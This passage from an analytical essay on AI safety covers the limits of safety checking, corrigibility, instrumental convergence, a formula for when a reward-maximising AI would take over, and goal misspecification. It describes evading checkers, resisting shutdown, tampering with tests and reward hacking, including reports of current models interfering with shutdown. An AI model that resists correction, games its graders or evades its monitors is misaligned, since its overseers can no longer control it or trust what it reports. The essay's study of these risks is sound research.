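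His conclusion that only "narrow" AI can have a lasting safety certificate depends partly on how he defines "general", because he calls a system general only if it can keep changing itself without restriction. A fixed model that matched people at every kind of mental work would be AGI by most definitions, but the theorem about self-modification wouldn't apply to it.

Gumbau Mezquita also does not think that a second AI could guarantee control of a superintelligent system. An overseer weaker than the system would see only part of its behaviour, while one strong enough to see everything would need an overseer of its own. His proof about weak overseers describes a system that misbehaves only on inputs the overseer never checks. This assumes a fixed set of checks, but an overseer could choose its checks at random. If a system misbehaved on 1% of inputs, 500 random checks would miss the problem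 less than 1% of the time. If it misbehaved on one input in a million, they would miss it 99.95% of the time, and one such rare failure might be enough for a superintelligence to escape.

### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. He asks which rules the gatekeeper could enforce if every decision needed evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table gives his results for three simple rules, where "yes" means one procedure works for all programs.

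| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these within a time limit | Yes | Yes |

A single forbidden action proves that a system is unsafe, but a clean record doesn't prove that its next step will be safe. As an example, Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The program is harmless if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote. It passed every test he reports, the longest of which ran for a million steps.

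The proofs in the first three rows assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. With a time limit, a gatekeeper can settle each question by running the program in isolation for the whole period. But Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can contain a copy of the gatekeeper, run that copy on the program's own code and then do the opposite of what the copy predicts. This makes the prediction wrong whenever the copy finishes early enough for the program to act on it within the time limit.

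This limit matters less if the operator can block the forbidden action when the program attempts it. A bank can decline a payment that would overdraw an account without having to predict which customers will attempt one. Blocking works only for actions that the operator's controls can recognise and stop, so it suits a rule such as "never send money to this account" better than "never do harm".

Pérez-Acle also tested how often the problem arises by chance. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step test caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. The hard cases were programs he had designed to defeat a checker. These results are reassuring about accidents, but much less so about a superintelligence with a motive to evade its checkers. Computability theory can't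 establish whether a superintelligence would have such a motive, for example to avoid being shut down.

A different argument, made by Yao (2025) in *The Alignment Trap*, is that proving an AI safe is "coNP-complete". For such problems, one unsafe input is enough to refute a claim of safety, but no known method can always rule out unsafe inputs in a reasonable time. Yao assumes that an AI counts as safe only if someone has proved that it can't cause a catastrophe on any possible input, and that society's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more capable. The first assumption concerns the worst case, and engineers often solve coNP-complete problems in practice, for instance when they verify computer chips. Under the second, AI would eventually have to meet a standard that no technology has met.

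### Whether control has to last forever

People who control a superintelligence imperfectly might need to keep control for as long as it exists, and one failure could be permanent. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's standard that a self-improving AI should have a low total probability of failure over many rounds of self-modification.

If the chance of losing control is 1 in 10,000 every day, the chance of keeping it for a century is 0.9999<sup>36,525</sup>, or about 2.6%. The table shows what happens if the risk starts at that level and then falls.

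| Daily risk after the first year | Chance of losing control within a century | Chance of ever losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 97.4% | 100% |
| Falls by 10% a year | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Is a half of the original in year 2, a third in year 3, a quarter in year 4, and so on | 17.3% | 100% |
| Halves every year | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Even a risk that shrinks towards zero can add up to certainty if it doesn't fall fast enough, though this may take a very long time. If the risk falls to a half, a third, a quarter of its starting level and so on, the cumulative risk is still only about 41% after a million years.

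The calculation also requires the daily risk to actually be 1 in 10,000, not just to average 1 in 10,000 across uncertain possibilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a method of control never fails and a 10% chance that it fails on one day in a thousand. The risk on the first day is again 1 in 10,000. But the chance of losing control over a century is about 10%, not 97%, because every year without a failure makes it more likely that the method never fails.

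The risk could fall over time if people learn from failures. Flying became much safer over the twentieth century, largely because investigators learned from crashes. People might be unable to learn from losing control of a superintelligence, and Yampolskiy repeats a common warning that they will get only one chance at the hardest version of the problem. But they could still learn from near misses and from the failures of weaker systems. The risk could also rise, because each new version could bring new dangers and people may give AI more access as they come to rely on it.

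Measuring the risk would be difficult too. To be 95% confident that the daily risk of failure is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would take a month, but the result would hold only if their failures were independent and the tests resembled real use. Copies of one model share the same flaws, and testers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over.

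### No guarantee and no control

A proof that nobody could control a superintelligence would have to cover every possible design. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky describes two forms such a proof could take. One would show that no AI could keep rewriting itself while maintaining a stable way of making decisions and a low total risk of failure. The other would show that nobody could reliably tie an AI's decisions to the results its programmers want.

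The undecidability theorems concern whether a checker could recognise every safe system. They do not prove that a superintelligent system cannot be controlled, because safe systems might exist even if no checker could identify them all. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If every superintelligence were uncontrollable, a checker that examined only superintelligences could be right every time by rejecting them all.

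Getting from "no guarantee" to "no control" requires a further assumption, either that the AI would find and use the gaps in its checks or that the risk wouldn't fall fast enough. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it is an empirical question whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe in a way its checkers miss, and that no general theorem can settle this in advance.

The lack of a guarantee still matters when a mistake would be permanent. A company can release a phone app without proving it safe, because it can fix the app after a failure. A company that releases a superintelligence may not be able to fix it afterward, so it would need to know beforehand that the risk was very low. Nobody can yet prove that about a large neural network, and a few years of successful tests wouldn't establish it either.

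## Whether an advanced system would accept correction

The undecidability proofs don't settle whether a superintelligence would have any reason to evade its checkers. If it let people correct it, they could tolerate imperfect checks and fix many mistakes afterwards. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction, changes to its goals and shutdown. The best-known argument that an advanced AI would not be corrigible starts from the observation that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and keeps that goal. The argument doesn't assume malice or a survival instinct.

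### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that advanced systems of almost any design will protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources unless their designers take great care. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so if it understood this, it would try to prevent shutdown. It would also copy itself to other machines and take computing power and energy, because these allow more chess. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, so the robot doesn't need to fear death to resist being switched off.

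The robot would protect its goal for a similar reason. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, programmers try to make the robot value checkers as well, and it resists because the change would mean less chess. Omohundro doubts that banning self-modification would help, since a capable system would treat the ban as an obstacle and might build a second system to do the forbidden work.

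Omohundro also expects advanced systems to make their preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles, which lets others profit. A system that can edit itself would remove such loops. According to a theorem from economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it were maximising a single numerical score, its utility function. Omohundro allows a few exceptions to goal protection. For example, a system might deter attacks by adding a desire for revenge to its goals and letting others see it.

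In 2012 Bostrom generalised the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, including self-preservation, goal preservation, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He combines this with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both theses are true, making an AI smarter or giving it a harmless-sounding task is not enough to make it safe.

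Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches. A program that considers only legal moves can't consider stopping someone from unplugging it, however fast its computer is. This is right about chess programs, which have beaten world champions for decades without resisting shutdown. The argument is less reassuring for agents that write code and operate other computers, because some of the actions open to them affect whether they keep running.

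### Could or would

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, find two claims in Omohundro's paper. The weak claim is that an AI of ordinary design could develop these drives. They think this is nearly certain, because each step towards the drives helps the system achieve the goal it already has. The strong claim is that such an AI very likely would develop them, which depends on four hidden assumptions:

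1. AIs would have different motives from a large share of humanity, or else those people would develop the drives too if they became superintelligent.
2. For an AI, the benefits of being harder to exploit outweigh the costs of maximising a single utility function.
3. Realistic AIs have goals that are alike enough, perhaps because they are simple, for one generalisation to cover nearly all of them.
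4. The drives would be so strong that an AI would sacrifice anything else to them.

The first assumption is necessary because many people turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. The second is doubtful because an agent that could be exploited in theory may lose little in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they rarely keep falling for the same trick until they are ruined. An AI that reduced everything it valued to one formula might also permanently lose whatever the formula left out. The fourth matters most for control. An AI might prefer to keep running, much as most employees prefer to keep their jobs, and still stop when its operators told it to.

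Armstrong and colleagues suggest treating Omohundro's argument as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves. Designers who expect their system to accept shutdown can then explain which of its features makes it depart from the model.

Southan, Ward and Semler, however, argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting any of its goals. This may show that giving up a goal isn't irrational, but an agent that expects its programmers to change its goal next week still has the old goal today, and so has a reason to stop them.

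### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the informal argument a mathematical basis. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and always follows the best possible plan. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged across many possible assignments of reward.

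A small example shows how the proof works. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can shut down, or stay on and settle permanently in room A or room B. The three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in an unknown order, so there are six possible assignments. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. With 99 rooms and a different reward for each outcome, staying on would be best in 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where the outcomes of one choice include a relabelled copy of the outcomes of another.

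One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man. Even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score, most make avoiding the ghosts the best choice, because a player who dies can reach only one final screen.

"Most" has a weak meaning in the theorem. If someone shuffles which outcome gets which reward, the versions that favour fewer options never outnumber those that favour more. The majority can be huge, as with the 99 rooms, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The theorem also assumes a perfect plan in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that power-seeking agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else, and they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power in their sense comes at other agents' expense.

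### Random goals and trained goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational superintelligence would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He points out that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to earn it, because they value their time more. An AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by stopping to gather resources.

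Gallow finds three biases. The AI leans towards acts with predictable results, towards acts that leave it more choices later, and in many situations towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or accept new desires that will make it choose A. Keeping its desires allows two possible outcomes, while changing them allows one. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, but a bias towards further choices is not a bias towards survival. For example, if the AI gets a new choice each time it survives a round of Russian roulette, and the safe option ends the game, the bias favours playing.

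These results depend on which desires Gallow allows. A random desire can attach value to any detail of history, including which act the AI performs, so for every act there are desires that favour it for its own sake. Companies are more likely to train an AI to produce results, such as profits or working software, and to care much less about how it gets them. Resources and continued operation help with most goals of that kind, so Gallow's argument is stronger against a claim about all possible goals than against a claim about the goals companies are likely to give an AI.

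In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an AI would have to seek power to an extreme degree to cause a catastrophe. Money is useful to nearly everyone, yet most people don't rob banks, because they also care about others and about the law. He also argues that the theorem supports the wrong step of the argument. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why nobody could stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to do so.

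Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of reward favour going there, which would give engineers an easy way to make AI harmless. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown. But then the number of states, which the theorem depends on, is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

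Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about a trained agent. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those numbers reversed, because people don't acquire values at random from their upbringing, and agents don't acquire them at random from training. Turner and colleagues noted that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward at all.

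Gallow and Thorstad give good reasons not to infer power-seeking just from the number of possible goals. Omohundro's argument still applies to a system that has a long-term goal in the world and understands that shutdown would end its work. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also defends a "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence. It adds that in many situations none of an agent's options clearly offers more power than the others, so the thesis doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

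### The off-switch game

Designers might avoid the problem by making an AI uncertain about its own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an AI that aims to do what a particular person values but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

In a simple example, an AI is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The AI does best by leaving the off switch alone, because it learns something about what the person values from their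 decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the action might be either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the person errs with probability e, they block some good actions and allow some bad ones, so deferring to them is worth 7(1 − e) − 3e = 7 − 10e. When e exceeds 0.3, this is less than the 4 the AI gets by bypassing the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

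When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the AI does better by deferring only if the person would be wrong less often than it would. An AI that was 99% sure its action was good would defer only to someone who erred less than 1% of the time. So an AI becomes less willing to defer as it becomes more confident. That may do no harm if the confidence is justified, but an AI that was confidently wrong would disable the switch when people needed to use it.

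Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly on unimportant decisions. In their formula, someone who errs 30% of the time with 1 unit at stake errs about 0.02% of the time with 10 units at stake. This would make an AI most willing to defer on the largest decisions. But people may understand a superintelligence's most important plans least, in which case they would err more often as the stakes rose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an AI facing a fallible person will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Uncertainty isn't always enough, though, since the AI in the example is still uncertain when e passes 0.3.

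### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

A more direct method is to make shutting down part of the AI's goal. Nate Soares and three colleagues explained in 2015 why this is difficult. Suppose an AI expects a reward of 10 for finishing its work and a separate reward for shutting down when someone presses a button. If the shutdown reward is 8, the AI benefits from keeping people away from the button, but if it is 12, the AI benefits from pressing the button itself or frightening people into pressing it.

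Designers could keep adjusting the reward for shutting down so that it always equalled the value of carrying on. The AI would then be indifferent between shutting down and carrying on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as the best that Soares and his colleagues achieved. But an indifferent AI has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. If repairing a broken button reduced its reward by 0.1, it would leave the button broken. Soares's team wanted a corrigible AI to report or repair faults in its safeguards, avoid deceiving its operators, and build the same properties into any successor.

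In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that the difficulty extends well beyond this design. Agents that satisfy a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to make sure the button is or isn't pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. One condition is that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Thornley proposes dropping that condition. For example, a coin-collecting AI could prefer six coins to five if it runs for an hour in both cases, but have no preference between running for one hour and running for two, however many coins each would bring. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever option came with an extra coin. Thornley's AI wouldn't give up a single coin to hasten or delay its shutdown.

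He and several colleagues have trained simple simulated agents to behave roughly like this. Nobody knows whether such preferences would last in an AI that could rewrite itself. Omohundro would expect it to close any gap in its preferences that others could exploit, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that the benefit might be small.

### When an AI would confront its overseers

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when an AI that cares only about its own reward would seize control. The AI receives a reward of 1 for each time step it keeps running. It values each later step at γ times the one before, so a patient AI has a γ close to 1. People shut it down with probability p at each step. If it cooperates, its expected total reward is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it takes over at once, it loses C and then receives γ/(1 − γ),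 with no further risk of shutdown.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The table applies his formulas to five cases. Its last column allows for failure and gives the chance of success above which the system would be better off attempting a takeover, if the attempt itself had no downside and failure meant immediate shutdown.

| γ | p | Value of cooperating | Value of takeover before costs | Highest cost worth paying | Chance of success needed |
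|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 99 | 48.7 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91.0 | 99 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 91.0 | 999 | 908 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.3 | 9 | 3.7 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.3 | 1 | None | Never pays |

A more patient AI would gamble on much worse odds. With a γ of 0.99, it needs about an even chance of success, but with a γ of 0.999, it would accept a 9% chance. Designers could remove the motive by making an AI care only about the near future, but it would then be less useful for long projects. People could also weaken the motive by using the off switch less often, but if they promised never to use it, they would give up the control they wanted to keep.

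Saklakov assumes that an AI values its own operation in this way and works out what follows. To argue that a real AI would, he relies on Turner and colleagues, but he overstates their theorem by applying it to "almost all" reward functions. He also proves that an aligned AI never confronts anyone, but this is true by definition because he models alignment as an enormous penalty for confrontation.

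His final theorem is that peace can't be stable if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, because people would foresee the attack and shut the AI down first. This assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. People can't yet read an AI's incentives reliably, so they might trust a dangerous system or shut down a harmless one.

### What tests of current systems show

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found little evidence of power-seeking in real systems and suggested that models were not yet goal-directed enough. More evidence has since emerged. In tests published by the nonprofit Palisade Research in 2025, some language models interfered with a shutdown procedure and continued their tasks. In 2026, the International AI Safety Report described early but limited signs of the capabilities needed to undermine human control. According to *The Veto Variable*,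 it is still an open question whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as undesirable.

The tests support Omohundro's weak claim, since they show that a system can resist shutdown even when nobody programmed it to protect itself. They don't establish the strong claim, because different training might remove the behaviour. A more capable system might also understand better what its operators want, including when they want it to stop.

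Perfect obedience in today's systems wouldn't settle what far more capable ones will do either. The AI in the first row of the table cooperates when a takeover has a 40% chance of success and attacks when the chance is 60%, although its goal is the same. Tests of its behaviour at 40% would find nothing wrong. Researchers could learn more by looking inside models for signs that they treat shutdown as undesirable whatever their task. If those signs were absent from systems that carry out long projects on their own, and stayed absent as the systems became more capable, that would be good evidence against the strong claim.

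## Whether a badly specified goal leads to dystopia

If a system resisted correction, a flaw in its goal might become permanent. The argument that this would end in dystopia, a lasting state of the world that is very bad by human values, has four steps:

1. Human values have many parts, including health, freedom, friendship and variety.
2. Any goal that people write down leaves some of them out.
3. A powerful system sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out if that helps it achieve the goal even slightly better.
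4. Losing some parts would make the world very bad, however much people had of the others.

Goal misspecification means that an AI's objective differs from what its makers want. Often the objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim, as exam results are for learning. Few people dispute that this can happen, but the remaining steps in the argument that it leads to dystopia are harder to defend, particularly for AI that learns from examples.

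### From King Midas to fragile values

In the Greek myth, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes his wish as incomplete, because he wanted to eat as well as to have gold.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the lesson to machines in a 1960 essay, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites in its account of the alignment problem. He warned that before people start a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they should make sure its purpose is the one they really want. The warning matters much less for a machine that people can stop in time.

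Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "perverse instantiation" for achieving a goal in a way that its makers never intended. An AI whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the goal is instead to make people happy, it might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom adds that the AI may well understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers intended.

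In a 2009 essay, *Value Is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that leaving out one part of human values could destroy nearly everything worthwhile about the future. For example, a mind with almost every human value but no sense of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. He thinks several omissions would be this damaging, though not all of them.

### When an omission is ruinous

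Whether value is fragile depends on whether more of one good thing can make up for the loss of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this with a mathematical model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's goal mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. The robot raises its score on its goal as far as it can. They proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends at the lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could still convert a little of that attribute into one its goal mentions.

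This isn't always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that welfare will eventually fall below any given level if two further conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be impossible or bad. Under some technical assumptions, this is true, for example, when each attribute matters less as people get more of it. Second, at least one attribute missing from the goal must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds for every incomplete goal, whatever method the robot uses to pursue it.

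For example, suppose people divide 10 units of resources between material comfort, x, and personal freedom, y. Their welfare is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as a quantity grows. A system that maximises x alone keeps moving resources from y to x. Welfare falls from 3.2 at (5, 5) to 2.2 at (9, 1) and −2.3 at (9.99, 0.01), and it continues to fall without limit as y approaches zero.

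A minimum value for y would limit the harm. If a constitution that the system couldn't change kept y at 1 or above, welfare would never fall below 2.2. If welfare were x + y instead, it would be 10 however the system divided the resources, so leaving y out of the goal would do no harm.

A flawed goal can also look like a good one at first. If the system starts at (2, 8), welfare rises from 2.8 to 3.2 as the system moves towards (5, 5), then begins to fall. Tests run while welfare was rising would show that the system was helping.

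The theorem covers goals that omit something. A goal that includes everything but with the wrong weights can be much less harmful, as the table shows.

| What the system maximises | Resources | x | y | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln x + ln y | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln y | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln y | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 9.2 |
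| x alone | 1,000 | Nearly 1,000 | Nearly 0 | No lower limit |

In the fourth row, the system gives freedom only 1% of the weight, but it has made the world a hundred times richer, so people end up with twice as much freedom as in the first row. In the last row, the extra wealth doesn't help. A system that gave a little weight to everything people value might therefore leave them better off than they are now. But if its idea of freedom were distorted, actual freedom would still be missing from its goal.

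Leaving something that matters out of a goal can also do limited harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation website whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. If all four are equal, their total is at most 20. Maximising only revenue and engagement gives a total of about 14.1, if the other two can't fall below zero. That is almost a third lower, which is a serious failure but not a dystopia.

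### How much a safe goal would have to include

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much people would have to tell a very capable system to make its goal safe. They study goals defined only by outcomes, such as curing cancer, rather than by actions, such as imitating a human expert. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal might make the world uninhabitable. Marklund and colleagues therefore attribute the danger to competence, and note that most known cases of AI gaming its objective have been harmless.

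One example is an AI that maintains a power grid's software. Its goal is to have few outages and to pass regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts itself down for protection. The AI loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The risk of a catastrophic blackout rises while the AI's score improves. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every trick beforehand.

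Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe goal must contain at least K/p bits of information about what people want. K is larger when good outcomes are rarer, and p is a capable system's best average chance of bringing about any particular outcome. When p is small, the goal has to specify many safe outcomes, because the system will be unable to achieve most of them.

This minimum depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that a perfect outcome scores 1, anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and a system whose goal contains no information about human values would score about 0.001. K is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about the length of a novel. Language models learn from far more text than that. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive figures by supposing it might take terabytes to identify even one safe outcome. For K to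 be that large, the uninformed system would have to score less than 1 divided by 2 to the power of ten trillion.

Half a megabyte might not be enough either, since the theorem gives only a minimum. But its main version assumes that knowing one outcome is good reveals nothing about whether similar outcomes are good, although people and language models routinely generalise in this way. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. The theorem gives a precise reason to worry about simple goals, but it doesn't establish that a goal learned from a large part of human writing would be unsafe.

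### Understanding, revising and limiting goals

Bostrom's examples date from when researchers imagined programmers trying to define happiness in code. Today's language models can explain why a permanent grin isn't what anyone meant. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company's public description of how its models should behave, relies on this ability. The models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and under human oversight. They should treat instructions as a signal of what people value, ordinarily the clearest one, so they can look past the literal wording when following it would produce a result nobody wants.

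This weakens the second step of the argument, because a goal no longer has to list every human value to include them all. But a model can understand what people want without having it as a goal, as Bostrom's AI does. Publishing a description also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a model that fits it. People disagree about what is valuable, so a model that served "what people value" would still need some way to decide whose values count when they conflict.

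People can also revise a goal after seeing its effects. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifying a goal to drafting a contract. Nobody can foresee every situation, so the parties often leave gaps for a court to fill later with better information. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can keep improving welfare in their model. In the example with comfort and freedom, people would tell the system to raise whichever was scarcer, then switch once it had overtaken the other.

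The proof requires a system that doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. The system must also let people change its goal, which an advanced AI might resist. People also have to notice what they are losing, which is harder for something like the well-being of a community than for advertising revenue. If the system might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

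Another remedy is to limit what the system changes. If it left everything outside its goal untouched, any improvement in its score would be a real improvement. In the example, it could raise x only by finding new resources. But the system would have to know what to leave alone, and its makers may not have thought of everything that matters.

Developers could instead limit how hard the system optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a little information about human preferences is enough for some goal to be useful if the system pursues it weakly enough. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Developers already do something similar when they keep a model close to an earlier version during training or stop training early. In the example that starts at (2, 8), the system does good overall as long as it stops before x reaches 8, but it is hard to know when to stop without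 measuring y. Companies also have a commercial reason to set the limit too high, because a less restricted system can do more.

Trained systems might not maximise anything. A neural network may have learned many habits that don't add up to a single goal, in which case nothing pushes the neglected values to their minimum. That would undermine the third step as the theorems state it and make the most extreme outcomes less likely. But a system with a misspecified goal can do harm without being a perfect maximiser, since moving from (5, 5) to (9, 1) already loses a third of the welfare in the example. Companies also reward persistence, because customers want agents that finish difficult jobs.

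### Whether a superintelligence would reconsider its goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. In the standard example, it turns the whole world into paperclips, including the people. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that this story relies on two meanings of "intelligence". To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, meaning human-like but greater abilities. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People can also ask whether an end is worth pursuing, and they sometimes give it up.

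Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program for playing Go. According to the usual argument, it would resist shutdown, as Omohundro's chess robot does, and realise that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. If it can look beyond the board to find threats, they see no good reason it couldn't also look beyond its goal.

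Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could consider the question and still keep its goal, because its present goal is the only standard it has for comparing goals. A paperclip maximiser would therefore almost always keep its goal, just as the chess robot would not come to value checkers. Häggström allows exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changed its goal, and promise to maintain a mountain of them if it did.

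Häggström also points out that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means only "more wins at Go" to the program, then the claim that sparing humanity is better is false by the program's standard, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to accept it. Häggström recognises that this argument assumes "better" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals. He leaves open the possibility that there are moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on, in which case a superintelligence might correct its own goal.

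Häggström's reply works for an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal. People don't seem to judge that way, and AI that learns from human writing may not either, so the disagreement is partly about what kind of AI companies will build. Reflection also wouldn't guarantee a good result. Müller and Cannon say there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that view. They also accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage.

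*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the more modest objection that people often misread Bostrom's original arguments. The arguments show that an intelligent machine could lack anything like human morality, but people often treat them as showing that it probably would. The possibility is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but how likely a machine is to have a bad goal depends on how it is trained.

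### Goals given and goals learned

Even when the reward is specified correctly, an AI may learn a different goal from the one its makers intended. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end. The training reward had fitted two goals equally well, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level, and the agent had learned the second.

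Better wording can fix a goal that people specified badly, but not a wrong goal that a system learned from a correct reward. To fix the latter, developers would need more varied training or a way to find out what the system had learned. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a particularly difficult case, which it calls reward-seeking, in which a model learns to pursue whatever its grader rewards. It reports that several advanced models reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward. Such a model can behave as intended whenever it predicts that the grader would notice bad behavior, so good test results don't distinguish it from a model that has the right goal.

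The two kinds of error can also combine, when a poorly designed test rewards cheating and the model learns something broader than the cheat. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also produced a weakened tool for detecting misaligned AI. Further training made it behave well in conversation but not when it was programming. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was allowed, the same cheating led to less sabotage and lying. This suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends partly on whether it treats the rewarded behavior as breaking a rule.

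### How often current systems cheat

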